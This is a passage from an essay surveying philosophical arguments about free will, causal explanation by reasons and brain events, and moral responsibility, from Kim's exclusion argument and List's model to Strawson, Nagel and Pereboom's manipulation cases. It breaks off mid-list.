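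The usual objection is that noise adds no control. If a random flicker in a few neurons tips the woman towards the job, she seems, if anything, to have less control over her choice. Mitchell answers that the noise only prevents the low-level physics from determining the decision, and the woman then makes it for her own reasons. He adds that people can deliberately shape their characters over the years, for instance by learning self-control, so the reasons they act on are partly their own work.

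This answer rebuts the claim that a noisy brain must produce random behaviour. But it leaves open whether the woman's reasons, and the way she weighs them, fully settle what she decides. If they do, they determine her decision, and a compatibilist could accept the whole account without the noise. If they don't, something that is not a reason makes the final difference. Mitchell grants that people must sometimes just pick one of several options that look equally good.

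Potter (2025) distinguishes five versions of the luck objection in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, a doctoral thesis that Mitchell supervised, and argues that a choice can be physically open and still be sufficiently under a person's control. "Sufficiently" is sensible because control comes in degrees. If the woman's reasons make it 90% likely that she will stay with her father, she has a good deal of control over staying. But that control comes from the influence of her reasons, and the 10% chance that she won't stay adds nothing to it.

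For that reason, most of Mitchell's theory doesn't depend on a gap. He thinks that when neuroscientists discover a mechanism of decision-making, they are discovering how the person decides. He complains that Sapolsky treats every such discovery as leaving less for the person to do.

Runyan, in *Including or Excluding Free Will*, comes much closer to a god-of-the-gaps argument. He starts from the poor record of models that use earlier brain activity to predict which of two buttons people will press. He says that when the best model of something is only probabilistic, either the model is missing a cause, or the thing is not fixed in advance, or both. He suggests that the missing cause might be the person. But measurement error can also make a model fail, as it did with the teenagers' grades. And if a person's action improves a prediction of her brain activity, the two may have a common cause.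 Runyan fairly warns that nobody has proved that neural causes account for everything. His case for the person as a separate cause would be stronger if he could say how brain activity should differ between when she is causing it and when there is only noise.

### What would count as evidence?

In *Free Will as an Open Scientific Problem* (2010), Mark Balaguer argues that whether libertarianism is true depends on what happens in the brain. He concentrates on torn decisions, in which a person has reasons for two or more options, can't tell which are strongest, and decides without resolving the conflict. He thinks that if nothing determines which option she picks at that moment, then she is the one who picks it, because she chooses consciously and on purpose and nothing else makes the choice for her. Whether any torn decisions are undetermined in this way is an empirical question, and he finds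 no good argument on either side so far.

Suppose a man is torn between two job offers, and his reasons leave the odds at 50:50. If neuroscientists could measure the state of his brain just before he decided, and found that people in that state took the first job 99% of the time, that would be strong evidence that his decision was not as open as Balaguer requires. If they found the same for every torn decision they studied, it would count heavily against Balaguer's kind of libertarianism. The shrinking argument therefore threatens such theories, because they make a claim about the brain that could turn out to be false.

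Evidence for libertarian theories would be harder to get, because an undetermined choice would look just like one whose cause researchers had missed. Physics doesn't settle the matter, because quantum mechanics has both deterministic and indeterministic interpretations, and physicists and philosophers disagree about which is right. Even if the world contains real chance, libertarian theories need it to occur at particular moments in particular brain processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, current knowledge of the brain gives little evidence either way.

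Some libertarians appeal instead to the experience of choosing, in which several options seem open. Many philosophers find it incredible that this feeling could tell us about the laws of physics. That reply is a little too general, since someone who feels herself falling can conclude that the laws of nature permit falling. But she would feel different if she were not falling, whereas a person whose choice was determined might feel just as free as one whose choice was not. Van Inwagen relies on the moral argument that we have good reason to think people are sometimes responsible, and that responsibility requires undetermined choices. Someone who is sure that responsibility requires undetermined choices, but has no independent evidence that such choices occur, might reasonably become less sure that people are ever responsible.

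Even clear evidence that a choice was open would not answer the luck objection. If neuroscientists established that nothing had settled the man's choice of job before he made it, Balaguer would say that the man settled it himself, and van Inwagen's spectators would say that it could as easily have gone the other way. Both descriptions fit the same brain recordings, so the remaining disagreement is about what makes a choice someone's own.

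## Can an action be explained by reasons as well as by brain events?

Suppose a neuroscientist traced every nerve signal that moved the thief's hand to the till and found no step missing or undetermined. Most libertarians would then have to doubt that he chose freely. Her findings would less obviously refute a friend's explanation that he took the money to pay off a debt. Many philosophers think both accounts can be true because one explains the action at the level of neurons and the other at the level of beliefs and reasons. If they are right, agency is a pattern in what people do and never filled a gap in explanations of the brain.

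### Having a reason and acting on it

In *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957), the Canadian philosopher William Dray argued that historians explain an action by showing that it was the thing to do, given what the person believed and wanted. One of his examples is Louis XIV of France, who eased his military pressure on Holland in 1688 and so left William of Orange free to invade England. The historian G. M. Trevelyan explained this apparent blunder by pointing out that Louis expected the invasion to start a long civil war, which would keep England busy while he did as he liked in Europe. Once we know this, we can see the point of what Louis did, even though he turned out to be wrong. Dray did not think we also need a general law about what kings do in such circumstances.

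Carl Hempel, who thought that every full explanation needs general laws, replied that Dray had explained why Louis's action was reasonable, but not why he did it. If Louis expected a civil war, he had a good reason to ease the pressure, but people often have good reasons for things they never do. Hempel thought the explanation must add that Louis was a rational agent at the time, and that rational agents in such a position do what makes sense.

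Hempel was right that Dray's account leaves something out. After an action, it is easy to find a reason that makes it look sensible, as with the bombed town whose defiance and collapse were equally easy to understand. But Hempel's addition isn't quite enough, because a rational person may have several good reasons for doing something and act on only one of them.

Donald Davidson made this point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). Suppose the thief owed money and also resented the shop's owner for refusing him a day off. Either would make the theft understandable, but suppose he stole only because of the debt, so that "he did it out of spite" is false. On Davidson's account, the thief's wish to clear the debt and his belief that the cash would clear it together caused the theft, and the grudge did not. On this view, giving someone's reason identifies a cause of the action and also shows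 its point, as Dray wanted.

Most philosophers of action now accept something like this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation*, a person's beliefs and desires could not explain what she does if they had no causal influence on her body. It lists Carl Ginet, Scott Sehon and Julia Tanney among the dissenters, who think that reasons can explain without being causes. They still have to say what makes the debt, and not the grudge, the reason for the theft. They could point out that the thief would not have taken the money if a friend had paid the debt, but on Woodward's test that shows the debt was a cause.

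Davidson also had to deal with Hempel's demand for laws, since no law connects being in debt with stealing. He answered that two events can fall under a law even if the words we use for them do not appear in it. Suppose a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a disaster reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. Then the event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but nobody would look for a law connecting newspaper pages, because the law is about wind and water. Similarly, he thought, the law that covers the theft might be about neurons.

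### Mr Gardner brings home some wine

Daniel Dennett gave the best-known argument that talk of reasons captures something a purely physical description leaves out, though the hurricane example could suggest that such talk is a roundabout way of referring to brain events. Taking what he calls the intentional stance towards someone means treating her as a rational agent. We work out what she probably believes, given what she has seen and heard, and what she probably wants. We then predict that she will do whatever serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

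Dennett imagines Martians who know so much physics that they can predict people's movements particle by particle. One of them competes against a human. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband will pick up some wine and bring his boss home to dinner within the hour. The human predicts that a car will stop outside the house and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation, and he can't understand how the human managed without one.

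Mr Gardner could have taken another road or bought a different wine, and he and his boss would still have arrived with a bottle. The Martian could calculate each of these cases separately, but unless he noticed that Mr Gardner had a plan, he would not know why such different movements all ended the same way.

In *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, the philosopher Christian List asks one taxi driver to take him to Victoria Station and, the next day, asks another to take him to King's Cross. Both succeed. The drivers' brains, cars and routes all differ, so it would be extremely hard to say in physical terms what the two journeys have in common. But we can easily say that each driver understood where List wanted to go and had a reason to take him there.

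A sceptic can reply that beliefs are a useful fiction, since we can take the intentional stance even towards furniture. Dennett's example is a lectern, which we might say stays where it is because it wants to. But saying this doesn't help us predict that the lectern will stay put, whereas we would have no practical way to predict where the taxi drivers would go if we ignored what they had understood.

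List goes further and argues that our best guide to what exists is what our best theories cannot do without. Unemployment does not appear in quantum mechanics, but economists need it to explain a good deal, so we reasonably regard it as real. He thinks the same is true of beliefs and intentions. This is a good argument that the pattern is real, but an indispensable concept need not describe any particular thing. For example, demographers can hardly do without the average family, although no actual family has 1.7 children.

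### If the brain event is enough

The American neuroscientist Sam Harris writes of a morning when he had coffee instead of tea, "The choice was made for me by events in my brain". List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, trace this popular thought to an argument by the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. Applied to a belief and a bodily movement, it runs:

1. Any bodily movement that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, such as an event in the brain.
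2. A belief depends entirely on what happens in the brain, but is not identical to any brain event.
3. If a movement has a sufficient physical cause, nothing else happening at the same time also causes it, unless the two are independent causes, like two assassins who shoot the same man at once.
4. A belief and the brain event on which it depends are not independent.
5. So beliefs do not cause bodily movements.

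List and Menzies add the premise that an action is free only if the person's mental states cause it. It then follows that no action is free.

The argument resembles Skinner's complaint that hours without water make thirst redundant in explaining why an animal drinks, but it is harder to answer. Thirst can be a link between the lack of water and the drinking, whereas a belief exists at the same time as the brain event that seems to make it unnecessary, so it can't be a later link in the same way. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes Kim's question: if every physical event has a physical cause, "how is a mental cause also possible?"

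Someone who rejected the first premise would need a gap in the physical causes for the belief to fill. Kim preferred to reject the second, by identifying mental states with physical ones. Davidson also thought that each mental event is a physical event, a view close to Spinoza's. List and Menzies resist identifying mental states with physical ones because the same belief can exist in brains that differ in many details. They reject the third premise, which treats causes at different levels as competitors. Under that premise, a belief could cause an action only where the brain event was not enough to cause it, just as God, in the view Drummond criticised, could act only where nature did not.

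### What made the monkey reach?

List and Menzies hold that the cause of an outcome is whatever makes the difference to it. Put roughly, C causes E if two things are true:

- If C were present, E would happen.
- If C were absent, E would not happen.

*Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle* takes its main example from work on artificial limbs for paralysed people. Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded single neurons in a part of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A computer program used these recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and it was right 67.5% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for guessing. The program used each neuron's average firing rate. Many different sequences of firing produce the same average, so many different sequences can go with the same intention.

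Suppose a monkey intends to reach for a piece of fruit, and does. Call the exact sequence of neural firing on this occasion N. The intention passes both tests, because the monkey would reach for the fruit if it had the intention and would not if it lacked it. N passes the first test, because the monkey reaches whenever its neurons fire in exactly that way. But N fails the second. Without N, the neurons would most likely have fired in a slightly different sequence that went with the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached for the fruit. So the intention caused the movement and N did not, even though N was sufficient for it.

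An intention need not always make the difference to whether an action occurs. If the monkey reached only when its neurons fired in sequence N, and did nothing when they fired in other sequences that went with the same intention, then N would make the difference instead. List and Menzies therefore treat whether an intention makes the difference as an empirical question, to be answered separately for each kind of action.

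One might object that they have chosen a weak opponent, since hardly any neuroscientist thinks that the exact timing of every impulse matters. A neuroscientist would cite the firing rates instead, and if these rise and fall with the intention, they pass both tests as well. This objection seems right, but it doesn't help Kim. The monkey's intention still makes a difference to what it does, and the intention and the firing rates can both be causes of the same movement, which Kim's third premise rules out.

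Kim also replied that causation is a matter of one thing producing another, not merely of what would have happened otherwise. On this view, neurons produce the muscle movements, which leaves nothing for a belief to produce. List and Menzies answer that Kim never explains what production is. If he means only that the cause is sufficient for the effect, his account counts too many things as causes. For example, a man who takes a contraceptive pill is certain not to become pregnant, but not because of the pill. Raatikainen (2018) argues more generally that Kim's premises do not fit any systematic theory of causation.

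The thief's family want to know what would have kept him from stealing. If paying off his debt would have stopped him and rearranging a few impulses in his brain would not, then the debt is the better answer to their question, whichever of the two moved his muscles. There may still be more to causation than making a difference, and the picture of neurons pushing muscles remains hard to give up.

### Four brain states and a fork in the road

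Nothing so far requires that the thief could have acted differently. List (2012) thinks that free will does require this, and that people can have real alternatives even if the laws of physics are deterministic. *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* supports the second claim with a small model. In a simplified version, the thief and the shop can be in one of four physical states at noon, and the laws of nature lead from each state to exactly one result.

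| Physical state at noon | Thief's state of mind at noon | Five minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | Torn | Takes the money |
| s₂ | Torn | Leaves it |
| s₃ | Not tempted | Leaves it |
| s₄ | Not tempted | Leaves it |

The middle column groups the physical states by the thief's state of mind. We write σ(s) for the state of mind that goes with physical state s, so σ(s₁) = σ(s₂) = torn means that he is torn in both states. His state of mind can't differ unless his physical state does, but different physical states can go with the same state of mind.

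List calls a system deterministic if any two of its possible histories that are the same up to some moment stay the same from then on. The physical histories in the table meet this condition, because no state in the left-hand column leads to two results. The histories described in terms of the thief's mind do not, because "torn, then takes the money" and "torn, then leaves it" begin in the same way and end differently. According to List, a person can do something if, at the level of agents, at least one possible history matches his own up to now and then has him do it. By this standard, a torn thief who takes the money could have left it. List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism", and Jerry Coyne, in *More about Christian List's confusing views of free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), also takes him to believe in a libertarian free will that is compatible with the physical determinism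 of molecules.

The mathematics is correct, so determinism in physics does not imply determinism in psychology. It is harder to justify using the coarser description to decide what somebody could have done. List argues that people ordinarily use "could" at this coarser level. Someone who says that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar is talking about Brutus's capacities as an agent, not about what was possible given the position of every particle in Rome. List adds that economists and psychologists explain choices by describing the options a person had, including ones nobody expected her to take.

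### Is the fork only ignorance?

One objection is that the thief was in either s₁ or s₂, and if he was in s₁, he was always going to take the money. Anyone who knew he was in s₁ would see only one possible outcome. The second possibility seems to exist only because the description leaves out which state he was in. If so, List has recreated the gap at a higher level, and "he could have left it" just means that we cannot tell from his state of mind what he was going to do.

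List has three answers. First, he says that scientists treat facts at many levels as real if their explanations need them, and the fork is such a fact. Second, he says that someone who mentions s₁ has changed the subject, because indeterminism in psychology means that a person's psychological state does not settle what comes next, even when we know that the person's physical state does. Third, he argues that there may be no lowest level. He and Marcus Pivato have shown that a world could consistently have endless levels, alternating between deterministic and indeterministic ones, and in that world no single level would settle whether the world is deterministic.

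The answer about changing the subject shows that the fork isn't ignorance in the usual sense. Even if the neuroscientist told everyone that the thief was in s₁, "torn" would still be a state that can end either way. The fork is therefore not the kind of gap that shrinks as brain research advances. List's endless levels help him less, because they are only a possibility. Even if they exist, their existence doesn't settle which level matters when we ask what someone could have done.

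But the fork could disappear if psychologists learned more. Suppose they found that torn people take the money after a bad night's sleep and leave it after a good one, and that s₁ goes with bad sleep and s₂ with good. A better theory would divide "torn" into two states of mind, each with one outcome. List accepts this, and says that a deterministic psychology would refute the kind of free will he defends, but he doubts that anyone will produce one. As evidence, he cites the fact that researchers can rarely attribute more than part of the variance in behaviour to genes, upbringing, education and friends.

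This is the same kind of residual as with the twins and the teenagers, and it is likewise weak evidence that people's states of mind leave their choices open. List's evidence for his view depends partly on what psychology leaves unexplained, although the view itself does not depend on a gap in physics.

Some critics doubt that physical facts can be left out when we ask what an agent can do. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a simple probabilistic model to argue that, on List's own assumptions, physical determinism does rule out doing otherwise at the level of agents. In the table, for example, the probability that the thief leaves the money is zero given s₁, and adding that he was torn does not raise it. *Compatibilist libertarianism* also argues that physical detail bears on what a person can do.

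### Does an open future give anyone more control?

Even if the fork is real, it may not be worth having. In the model, whether the thief takes the money depends on the difference between s₁ and s₂, which is not part of the thief's beliefs, desires or character. This is much like a random event in the brain tipping a decision. A tossed coin also has a fork if it is described only as spinning in the air.

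List answers that having options is different from behaving randomly. He discusses Martin Luther, who supposedly said of his stand against the Church that he could do no other. In List's view, Luther could have recanted, but standing firm was the only option he could fully endorse, so his choice was not random. List also requires that a person's intention make the difference to what he does. This fits the model if the fork comes before the intention. The torn thief might form either intention, and the one he forms settles whether he takes the money.

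Luther's intention and convictions seem to give him control over what he says, but it is less clear what the ability to do otherwise adds. For Luther to have been able to recant in List's sense, there must have been some arrangement of particles in which a man with exactly his convictions, in exactly his situation, would have recanted. Luther might reasonably have wanted there to be no such arrangement.

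Knowles (2025), in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, agrees with List that free will is compatible with determinism, but thinks List holds the wrong facts fixed. He argues that freedom cannot depend on ignorance, and he sees no good reason to ignore all microscopic facts. If someone has two pieces of shiny metal and wants to know which he can bend with his teeth, it matters which has the atomic structure of gold. Knowles also thinks List holds too many large-scale facts fixed. When Freddy goes to buy an ice cream, his options depend on the flavours in the van. His tastes determine which he picks, but it would be odd to count a flavour as unavailable because of them.

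Knowles therefore proposes that we keep everything outside a person's will fixed, down to the last atom, but leave his desires, values and character unspecified. If more than one action is consistent with what we have specified, he had alternatives. This also leaves a gap, but a deliberate one. We may know that Freddy hates pistachio, but we leave that out because we are asking what the van offers him, and learning more about his tastes or his brain would not remove pistachio from the options.

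In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) gives one more argument for the fork. He points out that a person's reasons usually explain why that person did one thing rather than another, and he thinks this makes no sense unless the person could have done either. But engineers can explain why a bridge fell rather than stayed up without supposing that its fall was undetermined at any level. They only have to say what would have kept it standing. Similarly, the thief's debt can explain why he took the money rather than left it, if he would have left it had he owed nothing. It could be true that he would have left it even if his actual state of mind, and not only his neurons, settled what he was going to do.

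## Does holding people responsible require that their actions be unexplained?

The thief's debt and the events in his brain may both explain why he took the £200 from the shop. Many philosophers separate explaining an act from holding someone responsible for it, and think that even a complete list of causes doesn't settle by itself whether he deserves blame. Their critics think that the further back one traces the causes of an act, the less fair it seems to make anyone suffer for it.

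### Accusing and describing

In a 1949 essay, the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that people use sentences such as "he did it" mainly to accuse, confess or assign responsibility, not to describe what happened. *Geach and Ascriptivism* (Duarte d'Almeida 2016) discusses his example, in which people see a man hit a woman and say, "Smith hit her." If they then learned that she got in his way while he was hammering in a nail, or that a bully forced him to hit her, they would withdraw or qualify the remark, although nobody would doubt that the blow landed. Hart inferred that the remark had never been a mere description of the blow. Barnes later took a similar view of the language of choice.

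If an accusation doesn't describe anything, no scientific description can contradict it. In *Ascriptivism*, the philosopher Peter Geach (1960) saw that this was part of the theory's appeal and showed why the theory fails. Suppose the owner says, "If he took the money on purpose, he should pay it back." Later she learns that he did take it on purpose, and concludes that he should pay it back. Her reasoning is valid only if "took the money on purpose" means the same thing both times. She wasn't accusing him when she said "if", so the meaning of the phrase can't consist in accusing.

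Geach also told a story about a man who fell out of a palm tree and killed someone standing below. The victim's brother wanted the man put to death. The chief told the man to stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb it and kill him by falling on him. The brother declined. He may still have thought that the man should die, but he evidently knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and falling by accident. Geach concluded that saying someone did a thing on purpose describes how it was caused, though he thought this kind of causation was not just a matter of one event following another.

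Hart accepted the criticism and disowned his essay. Duarte d'Almeida thinks Hart gave up too much, because his main argument concerned the word "unless". A contract is valid if both parties agreed to it properly, unless one of them was, say, insane or acting under threats. Hart thought that people likewise count as having done something unless an excuse applies, and that such acts have no further mental ingredient in common. Geach's point about "if" doesn't affect this argument.

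On this account, someone who tells the family that the thief "took it of his own free will" means that he was not forced, deluded or mistaken. These are factual claims, and none of them implies that the theft had no cause. But somebody has to decide what counts as an excuse, and a free will sceptic would say that determinism does.

### Where the law stops tracing causes

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), Hart and his colleague Tony Honoré argued that courts and ordinary people usually trace harm back only as far as a free, deliberate and informed act. In one of their cases, which Lipton (1992) retells in *Causation Outside the Law*, a man throws a lighted cigarette into some bracken. Just as the flames are dying, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. There would have been no fire without the cigarette, but Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the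 forest fire and the smoker did not. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds experimental support for the special place they gave to choice.

*Causing trouble* (2007), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, describes a 2007 case in which Britain's highest court applied this principle. A man named Kennedy had prepared a syringe of heroin for Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The judges held that Kennedy had not caused the death, because Bosque was an informed adult who chose to inject. They also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight round the arm of someone injecting himself. They wrote that the criminal law "generally assumes the existence of free will", with exceptions for the young, the deceived and people acting under threats, among others.

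Taken literally, this makes Bosque sound like Skinner's autonomous man, whose actions have no prior causes, but the judges were deciding who should answer for a death. They quoted the legal scholar Glanville Williams, who wrote that a voluntary act "is regarded (within the doctrine of responsibility)" as starting a new chain of causes. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law*, Honoré likewise says that lawyers do not think of such breaks in the causal chain as physical gaps in the course of events.

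Hart and Honoré's exceptions support this reading. They count an owner's carelessness in leaving a car unlocked overnight in New York as a cause of its loss, although the thief who drives it away chooses freely. If voluntary acts interrupted causation, they would do so every time. Lipton goes further and criticises the rule itself. In another of Hart and Honoré's cases, someone negligently left a lift shaft open, and a boy posing as the lift operator invited a man to step into it. Lipton would blame the boy but still call the open shaft a cause of the man's injuries. This seems right. Saying that the law stops assigning responsibility at certain choices is clearer than saying that causes stop there.

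Courts have to stop tracing causes somewhere. Honoré points out that if everyone without whom a student would have failed an exam shared the credit equally, her success would belong as much to her parents, her teachers and her doctor as to her. He thinks people would lose some of their sense of who they are if nothing counted as specially theirs. A sceptic can accept this as a reason to stop somewhere and still ask why it is fair to punish the person at whom the court stops.

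Hart, in *Legal Responsibility and Excuses*, partly answers this by imagining a criminal law without excuses. If people could be jailed for bumping into a stranger even by accident, they could do little to stay out of prison and could hardly plan their lives. A law with excuses lets most people avoid punishment by choosing not to commit crimes. Hart compares this to the law that sets aside wills and contracts made by mistake or under threat because they do not reflect what people really chose. Determinism would not remove these benefits. A will would still pass a house to the person its owner had picked, even if earlier causes had settled the choice.

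Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, argued that punishing the insane or the mistaken causes suffering for no benefit, since threats could not have stopped them. Hart replied that a law without excuses might deter more crime, because some people commit crimes hoping to fake an excuse. He thought we should want excuses anyway, since they protect individuals from being punished just because society would benefit.

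### What suspends resentment

P. F. Strawson (1963), in *Freedom and Resentment*, began with personal feelings instead of the law. Someone who treads on your hand while trying to help you may hurt you as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but you will resent only the second person. Strawson gave the name "reactive attitudes" to resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings, which all respond to the good or ill will that other people show us.

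Strawson divided the pleas that weaken resentment into two groups. Pleas such as "he didn't realise" and "he was pushed" change how we see the injury. We still see the person as someone who owes us consideration, but accept that he didn't fail to show it. Pleas such as "he's only a child" or "he's a hopeless schizophrenic" change how we see the person. We then tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude, in which we may manage, treat or train someone, and perhaps pity him, but can't really quarrel with him.

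Strawson argued that determinism supports neither sort of plea. It doesn't imply that everyone who hurts someone was pushed or didn't know what he was doing. It also doesn't imply that everyone is abnormal, because abnormality can't be universal. A nurse who stops resenting a deluded patient's insults does so because he can't take part in ordinary relationships, not because his behaviour has causes, since her colleagues' pleasant behaviour has causes too.

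This is a persuasive account of why people excuse someone, and it fits the earlier cases of epilepsy. Strawson's further claims are more doubtful. He accepted that we can view normal people objectively for a while, out of curiosity or to escape the strain of dealing with them, but he thought it practically inconceivable that a theory could make us do so all the time. He added that if we did have a choice, we should weigh what human life would gain and lose. But an attitude we cannot give up may still be unfair to its target, as envy sometimes is. And benefits to human life in general seem a poor reason to tell a particular prisoner that he deserves to be in prison.

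Strawson also mentioned people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing as candidates for the objective attitude. The philosopher Gary Watson explored this in 1987 through the case of Robert Harris, who murdered two teenage boys in California in 1978 and then ate their hamburgers. Readers who at first feel only outrage often find it harder to sustain when they learn how brutally his parents treated him. Yet Harris understood what he was doing, and his childhood had made him cruel but left him able to quarrel. Watson thought that part of what disturbs us is realising that we might have turned out the same way, but he did not conclude that Harris was blameless.

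### The teacher with a tumour

Stephen Morse, an American professor of law and psychiatry, uses the term "fundamental psycholegal error" for the idea that finding a cause of someone's behaviour is enough to excuse it. He argues that if causation excused people, it would excuse everyone, since all behaviour has causes. The law instead excuses people who could not reason properly or who acted under severe compulsion. A brain scan or a family history matters in court only as evidence of one of these conditions.

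Kittle (2022) points out in *Does the Automaticity in Human Behaviour Undermine Human Moral Responsibility?* that most philosophers who write about responsibility agree that it requires some kind of control. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza gave one of the most detailed accounts of that control in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They require that a person's way of deciding be responsive to reasons. He must be able to recognise reasons, including some moral ones, in a pattern that others can understand. In at least one possible situation, the same way of deciding must also lead him to act differently because he has a good reason to. Finally, the way of deciding must be his own, which means roughly that he has come to see himself as a fair target of praise and blame for what it produces.

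The thief passes the test if he knew that stealing would wrong the owner and would have left the money alone if she had put up a camera. He can pass even if determinism is true, because the test concerns what he would do in a different situation, not in exactly the same one.

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published a harder case. A forty-year-old American schoolteacher began to collect child pornography and made sexual advances to his young stepdaughter. A court convicted him and offered him a treatment programme instead of prison, but the programme expelled him for propositioning people there. The night before his sentencing, he went to hospital with a headache. Doctors found a large tumour pressing on his orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain involved in controlling impulses. After surgeons removed the tumour, the urges went away and he completed a programme.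 Months later, the headaches returned and he secretly began collecting again. A scan showed that the tumour had grown back, and the urges disappeared again after a second operation.

The teacher knew that what he was doing was wrong and tried to hide it, so he could recognise moral reasons. He also acted on at least some reasons, so he may well meet Fischer and Ravizza's minimum. But he said that he couldn't restrain himself, and the threat of prison had not stopped him. Alfred Mele raised a similar problem with an imaginary man so afraid of open spaces that he would leave his house only if it were on fire. Fischer and Ravizza thought that someone who can respond to one good reason to do otherwise can respond to any, which is hard to believe of either man.

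It seems better to treat responsiveness as a matter of degree. The tumour apparently made reasons that would stop most people, such as the harm to a child and the loss of a marriage, too weak to stop the teacher. That would reduce his blame, though people will disagree about how much. If a tumour had only made him cheerful, and he had then cheated on his taxes as carefully as other fraudsters do, the tumour would be a poor excuse, even if he would never have cheated in a worse mood. This supports Morse's view that a tumour excuses someone by damaging their control, not just by being among the causes of what they did.

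On this view, scientific discoveries can still undermine responsibility if they show that a person's reasons played no part in what they did. Kittle describes a 1978 study in which Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings, which were identical. People chose the pair on the far right four times as often as the pair on the far left, and then praised its softness or stretchiness. If most of the reasons people give for their actions were inventions like these, far fewer people would be responsible than we suppose. But the shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, so the study is weak evidence about choices where people have better reasons for one option than another.

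### The skier and the boulder

Daniel Dennett thought that many sceptics confuse causing with controlling. He compared a skier with a boulder that an earthquake sends rolling down the same mountain. Both descents may be fully caused, but the skier looks ahead and adjusts her path to get where she wants to go, while nothing controls the boulder. If she loses her balance and tumbles, she has less control over her descent, although it is caused to the same degree as before.

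Dennett made a similar point about a drone. If the pilot switches off his remote control, the drone spins away. Its path still has causes, but nobody is controlling it. Controlling something means anticipating what it will do and correcting it, which the past can't do. So a woman's genes and childhood don't control her in the way that a pilot controls a drone. A kidnapper giving her orders through an earpiece would be controlling her, and she would have an excuse.

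The skier's control is real and valuable, and determinism does not threaten it. It is less obvious that this control is enough to make her deserve to suffer when she uses it badly.

### How much of an act is up to the person?

The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised this worry in *Moral Luck* (1976). Suppose two equally drunk drivers swerve onto the pavement. One kills a child who happens to be standing there, and the other hits nobody. People blame the first driver far more, though he had no more control than the second. Nagel also imagined a man who became a concentration camp officer but would have lived harmlessly if the Nazis had never come to power. Another man lived quietly in Argentina but would have become such an officer if he had not left Germany on business in 1930. Neither man controlled his country's politics, the temperament he was born with, or the earlier events that shaped his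 choices.

Nagel wrote that if we discount everything a person did not control, the area of genuine agency "seems to shrink under this scrutiny to an extensionless point". He subtracts whatever is outside a person's control, whether or not anyone knows about it, so although his argument resembles free-will-by-subtraction, it does not rely on ignorance. He thought that when we view people from outside, as parts of the world, their actions start to look like mere events, yet we can't stop seeing ourselves and others from the inside, as people who act. He offered no way to reconcile the two views, and he did not conclude that responsibility is an illusion.

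Compatibilists can reply that controlling an act does not require controlling everything the act depends on. A skier controls her turns even though she did not make the mountain or choose to have good balance. We ordinarily excuse people when something took away their control, such as a shove from behind. It doesn't follow that the conditions that make control possible also excuse them.

This reply stops agency from shrinking to a point, but the unease about the officer and the man in Argentina remains. The officer has to answer to his victims' families and the emigrant does not, because only the officer murdered anyone. That justifies treating them differently in many ways. But if their characters were equally bad, and they acted differently only because of a business trip, it is much harder to say why one of them deserves to suffer more.

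### Choosing what to be like

Galen Strawson, P. F. Strawson's son, thinks that nobody can ever be responsible in the deepest sense. His argument, slightly simplified, runs:

1. People do what they do because of the way they are, including their wants and values.
2. To be ultimately responsible for what they do, they must therefore be ultimately responsible for the way they are, at least in the mental respects that matter.
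3. To be ultimately responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way, and must have made the choice in the light of preferences they already had.
4. They must then be ultimately responsible for those earlier preferences too, which requires a still earlier choice and still earlier preferences.
5. Nobody can have made an endless series of such choices.
6. So nobody is ultimately responsible for what they do.

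Suppose the thief stole partly because he cares little about other people. He could have tried to become kinder at sixteen, but whether he wanted to try depended on what he was like then. The argument doesn't assume determinism, because if a chance event had made him want to change, he would not have chosen that event either.

Dennett answered regress arguments with a parody by the philosopher David Sanford. Every mammal has a mammal for a mother, but there can't have been an endless line of mammals, so there are no mammals. The mistake is to assume there must have been a sharp first step. Mammals evolved gradually from animals that were not mammals, and perhaps responsible adults develop gradually from babies who are responsible for nothing. This is a good account of how children acquire self-control, but Galen Strawson can accept it and still point out that neither a child's first bit of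 self-control nor the wants that guided her use of it were her own doing. A long series of small steps doesn't give her the ultimate responsibility that was missing at the start.

Michael Zuckert replied more directly in a 1981 critique of John Rawls's theory of justice. He argued that if people had to deserve the qualities that make them deserving, nobody could ever deserve anything, so desert must in the end be based on something undeserved. For example, a runner deserves the medal because she ran fastest, and the judges don't ask whether she deserved her lungs. The argument works well for medals, which a fair contest can award on any announced basis. Punishment is a harder case, because it hurts someone who may never have had a fair start.

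The regress argument establishes that nobody creates himself from nothing. Whether blame requires self-creation depends on what blame is for. Galen Strawson explains ultimate responsibility as the kind that would make sense of punishing some people in hell and rewarding others in heaven. It is plausible that nobody could deserve eternal torment for acting on a character he did not ultimately choose, but much less plausible that the shop's owner must settle where the thief's character came from before she may resent what he did.

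### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom, a leading free will sceptic, argues that ordinary determinism is no better for responsibility than manipulation. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills a man named White for selfish reasons:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum deliberates, which makes him reason selfishly and decide to kill.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the start of his life so that he would usually reason selfishly, and this leads him to kill.
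3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist, with the same result.
4. Plum grew up normally in a deterministic world, and its past and laws lead him to reason selfishly and kill.

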